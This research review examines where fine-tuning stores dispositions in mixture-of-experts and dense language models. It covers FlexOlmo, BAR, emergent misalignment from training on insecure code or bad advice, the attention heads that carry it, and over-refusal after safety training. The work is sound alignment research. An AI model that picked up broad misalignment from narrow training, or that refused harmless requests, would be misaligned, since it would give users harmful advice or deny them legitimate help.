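Freezing the shared weights did little harm here too. On two mathematics benchmarks, the public model averaged 8.2. A dense copy that trained all its weights on the mathematics data reached 53.1, and the merged model reached 52.1 before any joint training of the router. The merged model scored slightly lower than the corresponding dense copy on code (18.6 versus 21.0) and slightly higher on news writing. The comparison somewhat favours the merged model because it runs four feed-forward blocks per token, while a dense copy runs one. But the dense copies lost much more outside their domains. The mathematics copy's news-writing score fell from 76.0 to 42.6.

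The frozen weights also keep the experts compatible. An expert depends on what attention adds to the residual stream and on what later layers do with its output. If each owner changes attention separately, each expert adapts to a different version of the stream. In a smaller four-expert test, the full recipe scored 51.5 on mathematics, compared with 19.3 for a variant without this coordinated training.

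Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) had earlier taken the opposite approach in *Branch-Train-MiX*, training complete copies of Llama-2 7B on mathematics, code and Wikipedia with every weight free to change. They then turned the copies' feed-forward blocks into experts and averaged all the other weights, assuming that attention is less specialised by domain. Finally, they trained the merged model on all the data together. Freezing the experts during the final stage barely changed the average score (34.7 compared with 34.6), and they infer that this stage mainly trains the averaged attention weights and the router.

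The averaged attention probably needed repair. When Shi and colleagues tested a version of Branch-Train-MiX whose final stage could use only public data, it scored 16.8 on mathematics, although the mathematics copy alone had scored 50.4. Averaging may not be the only cause, since the router also couldn't train on the private mathematics data.

FlexOlmo lets data owners withdraw their data. Only one expert and its router row are trained on an owner's data, so deleting both removes what the model learned from it. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at news writing but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. An optional step slightly weakens the guarantee of removal, because it adjusts all router rows together on public texts that a classifier picked for their resemblance to the private data.

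Deleting the news expert is different from confining it, because any token can use the expert while it is in the model. A token routed to four of eight experts will usually combine several domains. Shi and colleagues found that the router tended to favour the expert for the text's own domain, but also often chose the public expert and used different combinations at different layers.

They suggest that a developer could train an expert on toxic text, include it for research on detecting toxicity, and remove it for the general public. This is close to storing a disposition in a removable part. But they didn't test the idea, and they trained only by continued pretraining on documents, which mostly teaches knowledge and style.

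### Two cases where freezing failed

In April 2026, several of the same researchers applied the approach to post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) describes their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). The researchers started with a dense 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that could already chat and follow instructions, and added four domains: mathematics, code, tool use (writing structured calls to external functions) and safety (refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones).

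Each domain again had its own two-expert model. One expert, the anchor, was a frozen copy of the assistant's feed-forward blocks. The domain expert started from the same blocks as they were before the model became an assistant. Mathematics and code went through three training stages, including reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Tool use and safety had supervised fine-tuning only. More of the shared weights became trainable at each stage:

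| Stage | Domains | Shared weights that could change |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | Mathematics, code | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | All four | Embeddings and output head |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code | All |

Morrison and colleagues adopted this schedule because freezing all shared weights, as FlexOlmo does, failed in two cases. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a function-calling benchmark with the embeddings and output head frozen, and 46.4 with both trainable. A model without tool training scored 19.6. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward stayed flat when the shared weights were frozen. Reinforcement learning with all weights trainable raised the mathematics score from 41.9 to 55.8.

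Tool use failed because the training data marks function calls with special tokens that are new to the model. To write such a token, the model must give it a high score, which the output head computes as the inner product of the token's row and the final residual stream. If that row is untrained and frozen, the expert would have to push the stream towards an arbitrary direction without disturbing the scores of other tokens. The embedding table has the same problem on the input side. Training only the new tokens' rows would have been a useful control, but the paper trains both tables in full. The result therefore shows that it is hard to add new tokens when both tables are frozen, but not that experts cannot learn to use tools.

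The flat reward curve is harder to explain. Morrison and colleagues attribute it to attention in particular, but their comparison doesn't separate attention from the other shared weights. The learning rate might also have contributed. Their reinforcement learning used a rate of $6\times10^{-7}$, less than a hundredth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning, and experts that have to do all the learning may need a higher one.

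### Merging the experts reopens the shared route

After reinforcement learning, the mathematics and code models no longer have the same attention weights. BAR handles this as Branch-Train-MiX did, by averaging. It averages the shared weights over the domain models, then freezes them and all the experts and trains only the router, on 5% of the supervised data. Let $W_0$ be an attention matrix before the domain training, and let $\Delta$ be the change that each domain made to it. Tool use and safety never trained attention, so averaging over the four models gives

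$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\Delta_{\text{math}} + \Delta_{\text{code}}\right)$$

Because the attention weights are averaged across the separate models, a request for medical advice uses attention that contains a quarter of the mathematics update and a quarter of the code update, whichever experts the router selects. If reinforcement learning had put an unwanted disposition into the mathematics model's attention, a weakened version would be present for every request. Deleting the mathematics expert would not remove it, unless the developer had kept the separate models and recomputed the average without the mathematics one.

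The claim that BAR's domains are isolated thus applies to their training and benchmark scores, not to the merged weights. The benchmark evidence is fairly good. When Morrison and colleagues replaced a mathematics expert that had only supervised training with one that also had reinforcement learning, the merged model's mathematics score rose by 13.0 points and no other category changed by more than 1.1. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed the others by at most 1.9.

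The category averages hide some movement, however. As new experts joined, the mathematics category stayed nearly level, but its two benchmarks went in opposite directions:

| Experts in the merged model | Mathematics model's weight in the average | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, mathematics | 1 | 40.0 | 75.8 |
| + code | 1/2 | 37.3 | 79.8 |
| + tool use | 1/3 | 32.4 | 80.6 |
| + safety | 1/4 | 31.6 | 80.8 |

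The score on MATH, a set of contest problems, may have fallen because averaging diluted the attention update. But competition from additional experts could have the same effect, and the rise on GSM8K, a set of school problems, needs a different explanation. The scores are also somewhat noisy, since the paper reports both 36.8 and 40.0 on MATH for what appears to be the same mathematics expert.

Chat scores fell the most, from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in the merged one, even though the merged model still contained the frozen anchor. A drop this large does not require changes to attention, because the safety model scored 38.1 on chat before merging, when its attention was unchanged.

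### Spillover with attention frozen

BAR normally mixes general conversation data into each domain's supervised training. When Morrison and colleagues left it out and used only mathematics data, the chat score fell from 48.9 to 15.7 and the safety score fell from 51.3 to 43.2. On HarmBench, one component of the safety score, the model fell from 52.8 to 32.2. Supervised training on mathematics alone therefore made the model worse at handling harmful requests, even though the attention weights were frozen.

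The domain expert ran beside the anchor on chat prompts, so these results do not show that a disposition spread to inputs that did not use the trained expert. The embeddings and output head were also trainable, and they affect every token. Because the expert started from the model's state before assistant training, mixing in its output could weaken chat and refusal even without any training on mathematics. Adding general data to the training mix brought chat back up to 40.9 and raised safety to 72.7, so the choice of training data made a large difference with the same weights frozen.

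The full BAR model is even further from disjoint routing, since all five experts process every token. Morrison and colleagues tested lower numbers, training the router for each:

| Active experts | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

Good mathematics and code scores require at least four active experts, so each token has at most one unused expert per layer. The BAR paper's version of Branch-Train-MiX also improved sharply between three and four experts, from 31.7 to 59.0 on mathematics, so BAR's unfreezing schedule is probably not the reason four are needed. Safety scores depended much less on the number of active experts, perhaps because refusing doesn't require a long chain of correct steps, as solving a problem does.

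### Does behaviour need attention?

Morrison and colleagues suggest that freezing the shared weights worked in FlexOlmo because pretraining mainly updates knowledge, which feed-forward blocks capture well. They think it failed in their own work because post-training has to change broader behaviour, including attention patterns and the handling of new tokens. If they are right, developers could not confine a disposition to experts by freezing attention, because the experts could not learn it.

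BAR's safety expert is strong evidence against the general version of this hypothesis. Supervised fine-tuning with frozen attention raised its safety score from 51.3 to 94.6, and its score on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to break its rules, from 13.3 to 98.3. The general data in the training mix could explain part of the improvement, since the mathematics, code and tool-use models also scored between 72.7 and 79.1 on safety after supervised training. But training on safety data alone produced a score of 96.9. Refusing many kinds of harmful request is a disposition in the full sense, and the model learned it without any change to its attention weights. It also became somewhat too cautious, and its score on harmless requests that look harmful fell from 100 to 88.4.

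The embeddings and output head could change during this training, so they may hold part of the disposition to refuse. Freezing them too would show whether the experts can learn refusal by themselves. Safety training does not seem to depend on special tokens the way tool use does, so there is no obvious reason the experts would fail.

Attention patterns can also change while the attention weights stay frozen. If training changes an expert so that the normalised vector in a later layer shifts by $\delta$, a head's query there shifts by $W_Q\delta$, and the head may attend to different tokens. Experts can therefore redirect attention in later layers, but only through changes that the existing matrices respond to. For a disposition such as refusal, attention may already gather the information that a request is harmful, so the experts only have to learn a different response to it.

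The reinforcement learning result is better evidence for the hypothesis, but it may reflect the training method more than the behaviour. Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause, because Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks. A small number of trainable parameters can therefore be enough, and each BAR expert has about four billion. Where those parameters are, or how the optimiser updates them, could still matter.

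According to *the path not taken*, a summary of research on how training changes weights, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works in a different optimisation regime from supervised fine-tuning, and methods that train only a sparse subset of weights do not transfer well to it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads that emerge during post-training, cites evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning may mostly activate or rearrange abilities the model already has. If so, changing how existing parts of the model connect could matter more than adding content to feed-forward blocks, and attention would be a natural place to do it.

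The hypothesis still needs a test that teaches the same behaviour by both methods with the same weights frozen. BAR does not provide one because it varies the domain and the method together. The domain where freezing stopped reinforcement learning was mathematics, which is a skill, while the clearest disposition in the study needed no attention training.

Neither failure applies directly to the usual emergent misalignment experiment, which uses supervised training on ordinary text (insecure code) with no reward signal. Experts could probably learn this task with all the shared weights frozen, and perhaps the broad misalignment too. Any misalignment learned this way would be stored in the experts, but other prompts could still trigger it whenever the router sends their tokens to those experts.

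## Dispositions stored in attention, embeddings and other shared weights

Most fine-tuning allows at least some of the shared weights to change. In the ESFT experiments on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, training the shared weights and the router with every routed expert frozen taught the model its new tasks about as well as training the relevant experts. The shared weights therefore probably have enough capacity to store a disposition. However, updates to different shared components can have different effects.

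### What each shared part could hold

The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a head attends to. If fine-tuning adds $\Delta_Q$ to $W_Q$, the score between positions $t$ and $s$ changes by

$$\frac{(\Delta_Q\,\bar{x}_t)\cdot(W_K\,\bar{x}_s)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and the head copies more from some tokens and less from others. What it copies from each token still depends on the old value matrix. A disposition stored this way would be a different selection from information the model already extracts. For example, a head that passes on signs of a harmful request could come to attend to other words, so that later layers no longer get the signal that leads to a refusal.

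The value and output matrices determine what a head adds to the residual stream. Let $m_t$ be the weighted average of values that a head computes at position $t$, and suppose fine-tuning adds a rank-1 LoRA adapter $ba^{\top}$ to the output matrix. The head then adds an extra

$$(a\cdot m_t)\,b$$

to the stream. The direction $b$ is the same for every token, and only its strength varies. Attention weights normally sum to one, so if all the value vectors have some component in common, it survives the averaging wherever the head attends. An adapter that responds to this component adds nearly the same vector to every token, whichever experts come next. It works like a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, except that it is built into the weights.

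Changes to the embedding table are more local, because a change to one row affects the model only when that row's token appears in the text. But a chat model wraps every conversation in the same few formatting tokens, so changing one of their rows would affect every conversation. In the output head, adding $\delta$ to a token's row adds $\delta\cdot x$ to that token's score, where $x$ is the final normalised vector. This is enough to make a model more likely to start its answers with an apology, which tends to lead to a refusal. It is a less plausible way to store bad advice, which can be worded in many ways.

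Normalisation layers usually multiply each entry of the rescaled vector by a learned gain. Changing a gain amplifies or weakens that entry for every component that takes the vector as input, including the router. The gains can't add a feature that the residual stream lacks, and they affect many features together because most features are spread over many entries. The gains are also very few, about 141,000 in gpt-oss-20b.

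A shared expert has none of these limits. Like any feed-forward block, it can detect a combination of features and write a new direction in response, and it does so for every token. *SEAL* (2026) proposes using this as a defence by putting safety training into the shared experts, and tests it against attackers who know this and prune only the routed experts.

### Restoring and transplanting weights

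To find out which weights store a disposition, an experimenter needs the model from before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the change in each weight, and the experimenter can divide these changes into groups, such as shared weights and experts. A restoration test starts from the fine-tuned model, returns one group to its original values and measures the behaviour again. A transplant test starts from the original model and adds only one group's change. With LoRA, neither test needs further training, because the experimenter can switch off the adapters on the chosen matrices.

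The two tests can give very different answers about the same group. Suppose that each answer has an internal score, that the probability of a harmful answer is $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, and that the score is −5 in the original model. Suppose also that the change in the shared weights adds 2 to the score and the change in the experts adds another 2. The rates of harmful answers are then:

| | Original experts | Fine-tuned experts |
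|---|---|---|
| **Original shared weights** | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| **Fine-tuned shared weights** | 4.7% | 26.9% |

Transplanting the shared change raises the rate by 4 points, while restoring the shared weights lowers it by 22. The figures for the experts are the same. The two transplants therefore add up to only 8 of the 26 points, so an experimenter who ran nothing else would wrongly conclude that most of the disposition was stored elsewhere. The two restorations add up to 44 points, more than the full effect. The changes in the score add up exactly, but the changes in the rate don't, because the curve that converts score to probability is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

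Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If each change added 10 to the score, either one alone would push the rate above 99%, and restoring one group would make almost no difference, even though both groups contribute. The experiment therefore needs all four cells and a check that the hybrid models still write coherent answers, since the two groups of weights were trained together.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, ran transplants at a much finer scale, moving the weights of one attention head or one feed-forward neuron at a time. They used dense Llama models of 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, and tested whether the model followed instructions such as writing only in capitals. Instead of reading the answers, they first extracted a direction $v$ in the residual stream that separates prompts with the instruction from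 prompts without it. Let $F(M)$ be the cosine similarity between model $M$'s vector at that point and $v$. The score of a component $c$ is the fraction of the gap between the two models that its weights close, averaged over prompts:

$$E(c) = \frac{F(M_{\text{base}}\text{ with }c\text{ from }M_{\text{tuned}}) - F(M_{\text{base}})}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}) - F(M_{\text{base}})}$$

Sun and colleagues compared weight patching with activation patching, which copies a component's output from one model into the other without changing the weights. On the capitals task, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly identified feed-forward neurons in the early layers. Disabling the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. They conclude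 that the neurons are candidate storage sites for the behaviour, and that the heads collect and route what the neurons produce. The early neurons also had threshold-like effects. Disabling a fairly small set of them could make performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the collapse.

Sun and colleagues' method may underestimate how much attention heads store. For each head, they moved only the query and output matrices, because several heads in these models can share the same keys and values. Their per-head results therefore leave out anything that instruction tuning stored in the key and value matrices. Following a format instruction is also quite different from giving harmful advice. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a head that is important for a behaviour stores it in its own weights.

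### Emergent misalignment in dense models

Nearly all the evidence on where emergent misalignment is stored comes from dense models. Training an adapter in just one layer can be enough to cause it. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, training on insecure code caused strong misalignment when the adapter was at layer 21 or 41, moderate misalignment at layer 31 and almost none at layer 51. The adapters also made the model less coherent, especially at layer 21. The experiment varied the adapter's depth, so it doesn't separate the effects of attention and feed-forward blocks.

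An even smaller change can cause emergent misalignment in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B. With one rank-1 adapter on the down-projection of layer 24, the last matrix in the feed-forward block, the model gave 9.5% misaligned answers after training on extreme-sports advice, 16% after bad medical advice and 21.5% after risky financial advice. More than 99.5% of the answers were coherent. The attention weights stayed fixed, so emergent misalignment does not require changing them.

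Every token in a dense model uses the feed-forward block, so for confinement the block counts as a shared weight. An adapter on it corresponds to an adapter on a shared expert. Although routed experts are also feed-forward blocks, the dense result therefore does not establish whether an adapter inside one would cause the same broad misalignment.

The opposite experiment, training attention alone on a dataset known to cause emergent misalignment, does not seem to have been published. Embeddings are easier to rule out, at least for some training recipes. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) puts LoRA adapters on all attention and feed-forward matrices and freezes the embedding layers, so any misalignment in its models must be stored elsewhere.

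It would be unwise to compare the percentages across these experiments, because a gap of a few points between two adapter placements could have a cause other than placement. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that misalignment rates depend on the small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds, and find that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), both a single adapter and adapters throughout the model produced misalignment, but the effect was sensitive to details such as the length of the training answers.

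### The recurring attention heads

The most direct evidence about attention comes from Haseeb and Tahir (2026), *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, with adapters on both attention and feed-forward matrices. For each fine-tuned model, they estimated a direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. All three estimates used the same pairs of answers, written by the medical model. They ranked the attention heads by copying one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measuring how far this moved the original model's vector at layer 23 towards that direction.

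Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, ranked in the top five of 368 candidates in all three models. If the rankings were random and independent, the expected number of such heads would be below 0.001. But the three models share starting weights, and a head that already strongly influenced layer 23 could rank highly after almost any fine-tuning, so the overlap alone does not connect the heads to misalignment.

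The causal tests give stronger evidence of a connection. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model while the fine-tuned model wrote answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
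| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Replacing five of the 576 attention heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the finance and sports models without making their answers less coherent. The effect was smaller in the medical model, where the 95% interval for the difference from the random sets runs from 2 to 20 points. The test used nine prompts with 16 answers each, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but their direction is the same in all three models.

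Putting the fine-tuned outputs of the five heads into the original model recovered about a fifth of the shift at layer 23 for the medical model and about half for the other two. Haseeb and Tahir measured this recovery on the internal direction and don't report whether the original model then gave harmful answers. They also exchanged the three recurring heads' outputs between the fine-tuned models. On average, a head output from another model restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers, so the heads seem to have similar functions in all three models.

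These attention heads probably carry the disposition, but whether they also store it is unknown. A head's output depends on its own weights and on the residual stream it reads, which already contains the effects of every adapter in earlier layers. Replacing the output with the original model's version removes both influences together. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method does not isolate the weight changes responsible. Their results would look much the same if early feed-forward adapters produced the misaligned signal and the heads in layers 18 and 21 passed it on, as Sun and colleagues found for formatting instructions. Switching off only the attention adapters in the same three models would help settle the question and require little more than generating a few hundred answers.

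In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three dense models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then swapped the keys and values that the original and fine-tuned models compute for each token. When the original Qwen2.5-7B wrote answers using keys and values from a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 4.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and none for the original alone. When the fine-tuned models used the original keys and values, misalignment and the other learned dispositions mostly disappeared.

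They sort behaviours by whether the fine-tuned keys and values are enough to produce the behaviour, and whether the fine-tuned model relies on those keys and values. Misalignment and sycophancy mostly meet both criteria, while skills such as converting sentences into structured commands mostly meet neither. The distinction is less clear at higher learning rates and with full fine-tuning, where the models seem to depend less on the altered keys and values.

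In these models, misalignment reaches the answer largely through attention, but that doesn't show that the attention weights changed in any important way. A key is $W_K\bar{x}$, and it changes if fine-tuning alters either $W_K$ or the vector $\bar{x}$ that earlier feed-forward blocks helped to produce. Loos and Eberle trained adapters on all linear modules, so either could have changed.

Training may also use different weights when something blocks the usual ones. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, penalises changes associated with misalignment at layer 20. Misalignment still returned after two epochs on financial data, at about 32%. Replacing the prompt's internal vectors with the original model's reduced misalignment more in the layers before layer 20 than at or after it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) prevented broad misalignment by removing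 a small set of directions from the residual stream throughout training. Removing the same directions from the weight gradient had no effect, perhaps because weights that don't write to a direction can still produce it once later layers transform their output. The place where one training run stored a disposition may therefore be only one of several that could have held it.

### Is a general disposition easier to learn?

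Training data that contains only bad medical advice could teach a model to give bad medical advice and nothing else, but the model often learns something broader. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Soligo and colleagues, who compared the two outcomes and concluded that emergent misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to the task. If so, the model learns the broader behaviour because training favours it over the narrow solution, which exists but is harder to reach.

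The toy model from the discussion of gradients can show how such a preference could arise, and whether it depends on the weights being shared. Its output is $s\cdot x + e\cdot x$, where $s$ is a shared vector and $e$ belongs to the expert that the input selects. Training asks for an output of 1 on $x_A=(1,0)$. A narrow solution must also give 0 on $x_B=(0.6,0.8)$, which uses another expert. For inputs of length 1, if only the shared vector can change, the smallest change that meets both conditions has length

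$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the similarity of the two inputs. Without the condition on $x_B$, a length of 1 is enough. Here $c=0.6$, so the narrow solution is 25% longer. At a similarity of 0.9 it would have to be 2.3 times as long, because almost anything that affects one input affects the other.

Allowing the experts to change makes the narrow solution relatively cheaper:

| Weights that can change | Smallest change that fits $x_A$ | Smallest change that also gives 0 on $x_B$ | Extra cost |
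|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vector | 1.00 | 1.25 | 25% |
| Shared vector and experts | 0.71 | 0.74 | 5% |
| Experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Plain gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest change that fits the training data. If those data cover only $x_A$, it makes no additional change to fit $x_B$. In this model, the argument that the general solution is easier therefore applies fully to weights that every domain uses, but not to an expert that only one domain uses, where the narrow solution is the default. When both the shared weights and the experts can change, the experts reduce the size of the change needed for the narrow solution, but not below that needed for the general one, and training still settles on the general solution. The last row also requires disjoint routing, which models rarely have.

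Large language models are not linear, and their fine-tuning does not start from zero in any useful sense, but there is some evidence that the preference exists in practice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning-rate schedules on one narrow dataset to see whether training would settle on a different solution. They found no strong run that kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is a null result from one setting, and an explicit penalty for changes outside the domain might have found a solution that the new schedules did not.

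Li and colleagues dispute how widely the general solution applies. They trained six dense models on up to four harmful datasets each, for 12 combinations in all, and scored the answers to 822 user prompts for how evil they were. The further a prompt's vector in the original model was from the average of the training prompts, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Advice and the same content rewritten as code caused very different amounts of misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5% for the less effective format. Directions associated with misalignment also did not always carry over from one dataset to another.

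This fits the first-order formula for shared weights, in which the effect of training on another input grows with the similarity $h_A\cdot h_B$. By that formula, a disposition in shared weights would be strongest on prompts that resemble the training data and would weaken as prompts become less similar, with no boundary at the edge of the domain. But the correlation uses the layer that fits best in each setting, and similarity can matter for feed-forward blocks as well as for attention. The result therefore supports the idea that spread is graded but does not show which weights cause it.

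### What common adapter set-ups train

In many fine-tuned mixture-of-experts models, the matrices chosen before training to get adapters partly determine where a disposition is stored. Fine-tuning libraries differ in which matrices they adapt, and the difference can be hard to see.

The trouble comes from how software stores the experts. Most LoRA tools look for PyTorch's standard linear-layer module, but many implementations pack all the experts of a layer into one three-dimensional array, which is not a linear module. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* recommends the setting "all-linear" for one method of initializing LoRA on compressed models, since it is best to adapt as many layers as possible. On a model with packed experts, that setting can miss the experts altogether.

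This came up within about a day of the release of gpt-oss. In a GitHub thread by hiyouga (2025), who was adding support for the models to a fine-tuning framework, Benjamin Bossan commented that the recipe adapted only the standard linear layers and that adapting the experts required a separate option. As an example, he pointed to a recipe from OpenAI, which appears to be *Fine-tuning a Multilingual Reasoner with Hugging Face*. Anyone who fine-tuned gpt-oss with the thread's recipe as it then stood would have trained attention and left every expert unchanged, so any disposition this training added would have to be outside the experts.

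Other frameworks handle the problem differently:

- VeOmni's *LoRA Fine-Tuning* guide also lists packed experts as a separate target, but on models that have them, asking for the usual feed-forward matrices by name includes the experts automatically.
- NVIDIA's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)* guide gives all linear layers as the default, in attention and in the feed-forward blocks.
- Oumi accepts "all-linear" or a list of module names, and has a separate setting for parameters that are not modules.

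VeOmni also has an option to share one adapter among all the experts in a layer, whereas by default each expert has its own. The shared adapter's matrices sit inside the expert block and look like expert weights, but every token trains and uses them. A developer who wanted isolation and checked only that attention was frozen would miss this.

A practical reason to leave the experts out of fine-tuning is that it leaves far fewer parameters to train. In gpt-oss-20b, rank-16 adapters on all the attention matrices have about 8 million parameters, while separate rank-16 adapters on every expert have about 177 million. But in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, adapters on attention alone learned the trained tasks less well than adapters on the expert block and did more damage to general ability. *Parameter-Efficient Routed Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested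 OLMoE and Mixtral and found that adapters with their own routing did up to 17.2% better, in relative terms, than methods that ignore the mixture-of-experts structure. Adapters that use this structure may therefore be better for both performance and isolation, although neither study measured how far a disposition spreads.

### Where the disposition goes when everything can change

Attention-only adapters can show at most that attention can store a disposition, not that training would store it there if the experts could also change. The same limit applies to the rank-1 feed-forward adapter in Qwen2.5-14B and to BAR's safety expert, which learned to refuse while attention was frozen. In each experiment, training could change only some of the weights, so any new disposition had to come from changes to those weights.

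Research on safety training in mixture-of-experts models has mostly varied which weights are trained. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares training only the experts it identifies as critical for safety, training only the router, and training all parameters. Expert-only training blocked the attack it targeted but was less robust to other attacks. Router-only training did not produce stable refusals. The fully trained model resisted attacks well but refused far too many harmless requests. These results help a developer choose which weights to train, but they don't show which weights in the fully trained model hold the tendency to refuse.

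Emergent misalignment occurs in mixture-of-experts models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, and both became less aligned on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues. The paper compares the models' responses, so it does not show where in the models the change occurred. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) cites indirect evidence that attention contributes substantially to refusal in mixture-of-experts models, but describes the relative contributions of attention and the experts as unmeasured.

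No mixture-of-experts study seems to have fine-tuned all the weights on a narrow harmful task and then restored or transplanted the shared weights and the experts separately. Existing arguments suggest that both would hold part of the resulting disposition. Shared weights get a gradient from every training token and cannot easily learn a change that affects only the narrow task, so they are a likely place for a broad disposition. Experts could also hold one, because they have far more parameters, and in dense models a small change to one feed-forward block is enough to produce it. In the toy case with an Adam-like optimiser, the change divides about equally between the two, but that figure depends on assumptions no one has checked in a real model.

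The missing experiment would fill in a two-by-two table like the one above with misalignment rates from an open model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Unlike in a dense model, restoring attention can cause routing drift, so misalignment could fall because tokens no longer reach the experts that learned it, rather than because attention stored it. To separate these explanations, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with each token's experts fixed to those that the fully fine-tuned model selects.

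## How one expert's output reaches tokens handled by other experts

Suppose fine-tuning changes one expert in one layer and leaves the shared weights, the router and all other experts unchanged. Any disposition the training produced is then stored in that expert, but the expert's output can still reach tokens that the router sends to other experts.

### From one token to the next

Let the changed expert be number $i$ in layer $\ell$, and let the router select it for the token at position $s$. Nothing earlier in the computation has changed. The expert's routing weight is also the same, because the router scores the token before the expert acts. After layer $\ell$, the stream at position $s$ therefore differs from its old value by exactly

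$$\delta_s = g_{si}\left(F_i^{\text{new}}(\bar{u}_s) - F_i^{\text{old}}(\bar{u}_s)\right)$$

Part of the effect on the model's output is direct. Layers only add to the stream, as *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also notes, so $\delta_s$ is still in the final vector unless a later layer cancels it. If $\delta_s$ points towards the output head's rows for certain words, those words get higher scores.

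The difference also enters every later layer at position $s$. The experts in those layers have the same weights but receive a different input, so their outputs change. The new input can also change which experts the router selects, to the extent that $\delta_s$ lies in the part of the stream that *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) calls visible to the router.

Attention carries the difference to other positions. Let $v$ be the change that $\delta_s$ causes in the normalised vector at $s$ in the next layer. If the attention weights stay the same, a head at a later position $t$ adds an extra

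$$a_{ts}\,W_O W_V v$$

to the stream at $t$. The attention weights usually change too, because the key at $s$ is different. The score between $t$ and $s$ changes by $(W_Q\bar{x}_t)\cdot(W_K v)/\sqrt{d}$. After this step, the vector at $t$ is itself different. Its own experts receive a changed input even if the router never sends $t$ to expert $i$.

The number of layers above an expert limits how far its output can spread. An expert in the last layer has no attention layers after it, so it can affect only the predictions at the positions it processes. If the expert is in the first layer, every later attention layer can pass its output on to other positions.

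### A worked example

Let $v$ be a unit vector. Suppose that one head at position $t$ gives position $s$ an attention weight of 0.3, and that its value and output matrices together keep half the vector's length. The head then delivers

$$0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$$

of a unit to a token that never used the changed expert.

$t$ can receive more of the difference when several earlier tokens carry the same vector. If five tokens carry it and the head gives them 0.6 of its attention in total, $t$ receives 0.3. $t$ can also pass the difference on. A later token that does not attend to $s$ but gives $t$ an attention weight of 0.3 in the next layer receives $0.3\times0.5\times0.15$, or about 0.02. This matters in a model such as gpt-oss-20b, where half of the layers attend only to the preceding 128 tokens, because a token too far from $s$ to attend to it in those layers can still receive the difference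 through tokens in between.

Position $s$ keeps its changed vector, so later layers can copy from it again. Four layers with the same numbers would deliver 0.6 in total if all four heads wrote in the same direction. Real heads write in different directions, so their contributions may partly cancel.

Whether 0.15 is a lot depends on the rest of the stream. If the vector at $t$ has a length of 50, the addition is only 0.3% of it. It could still matter if later layers are very sensitive to that direction, which only experiments can establish.

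### Three experts that affect the whole text

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) documents one such path. Three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B produce far larger outputs than almost all others. They are in three early layers, and the router gives them exceptionally high scores for the first token of a text. Their outputs make a few entries of that token's vector enormous. Attention heads in later layers then give the first token most of their attention, a pattern known as an attention sink.

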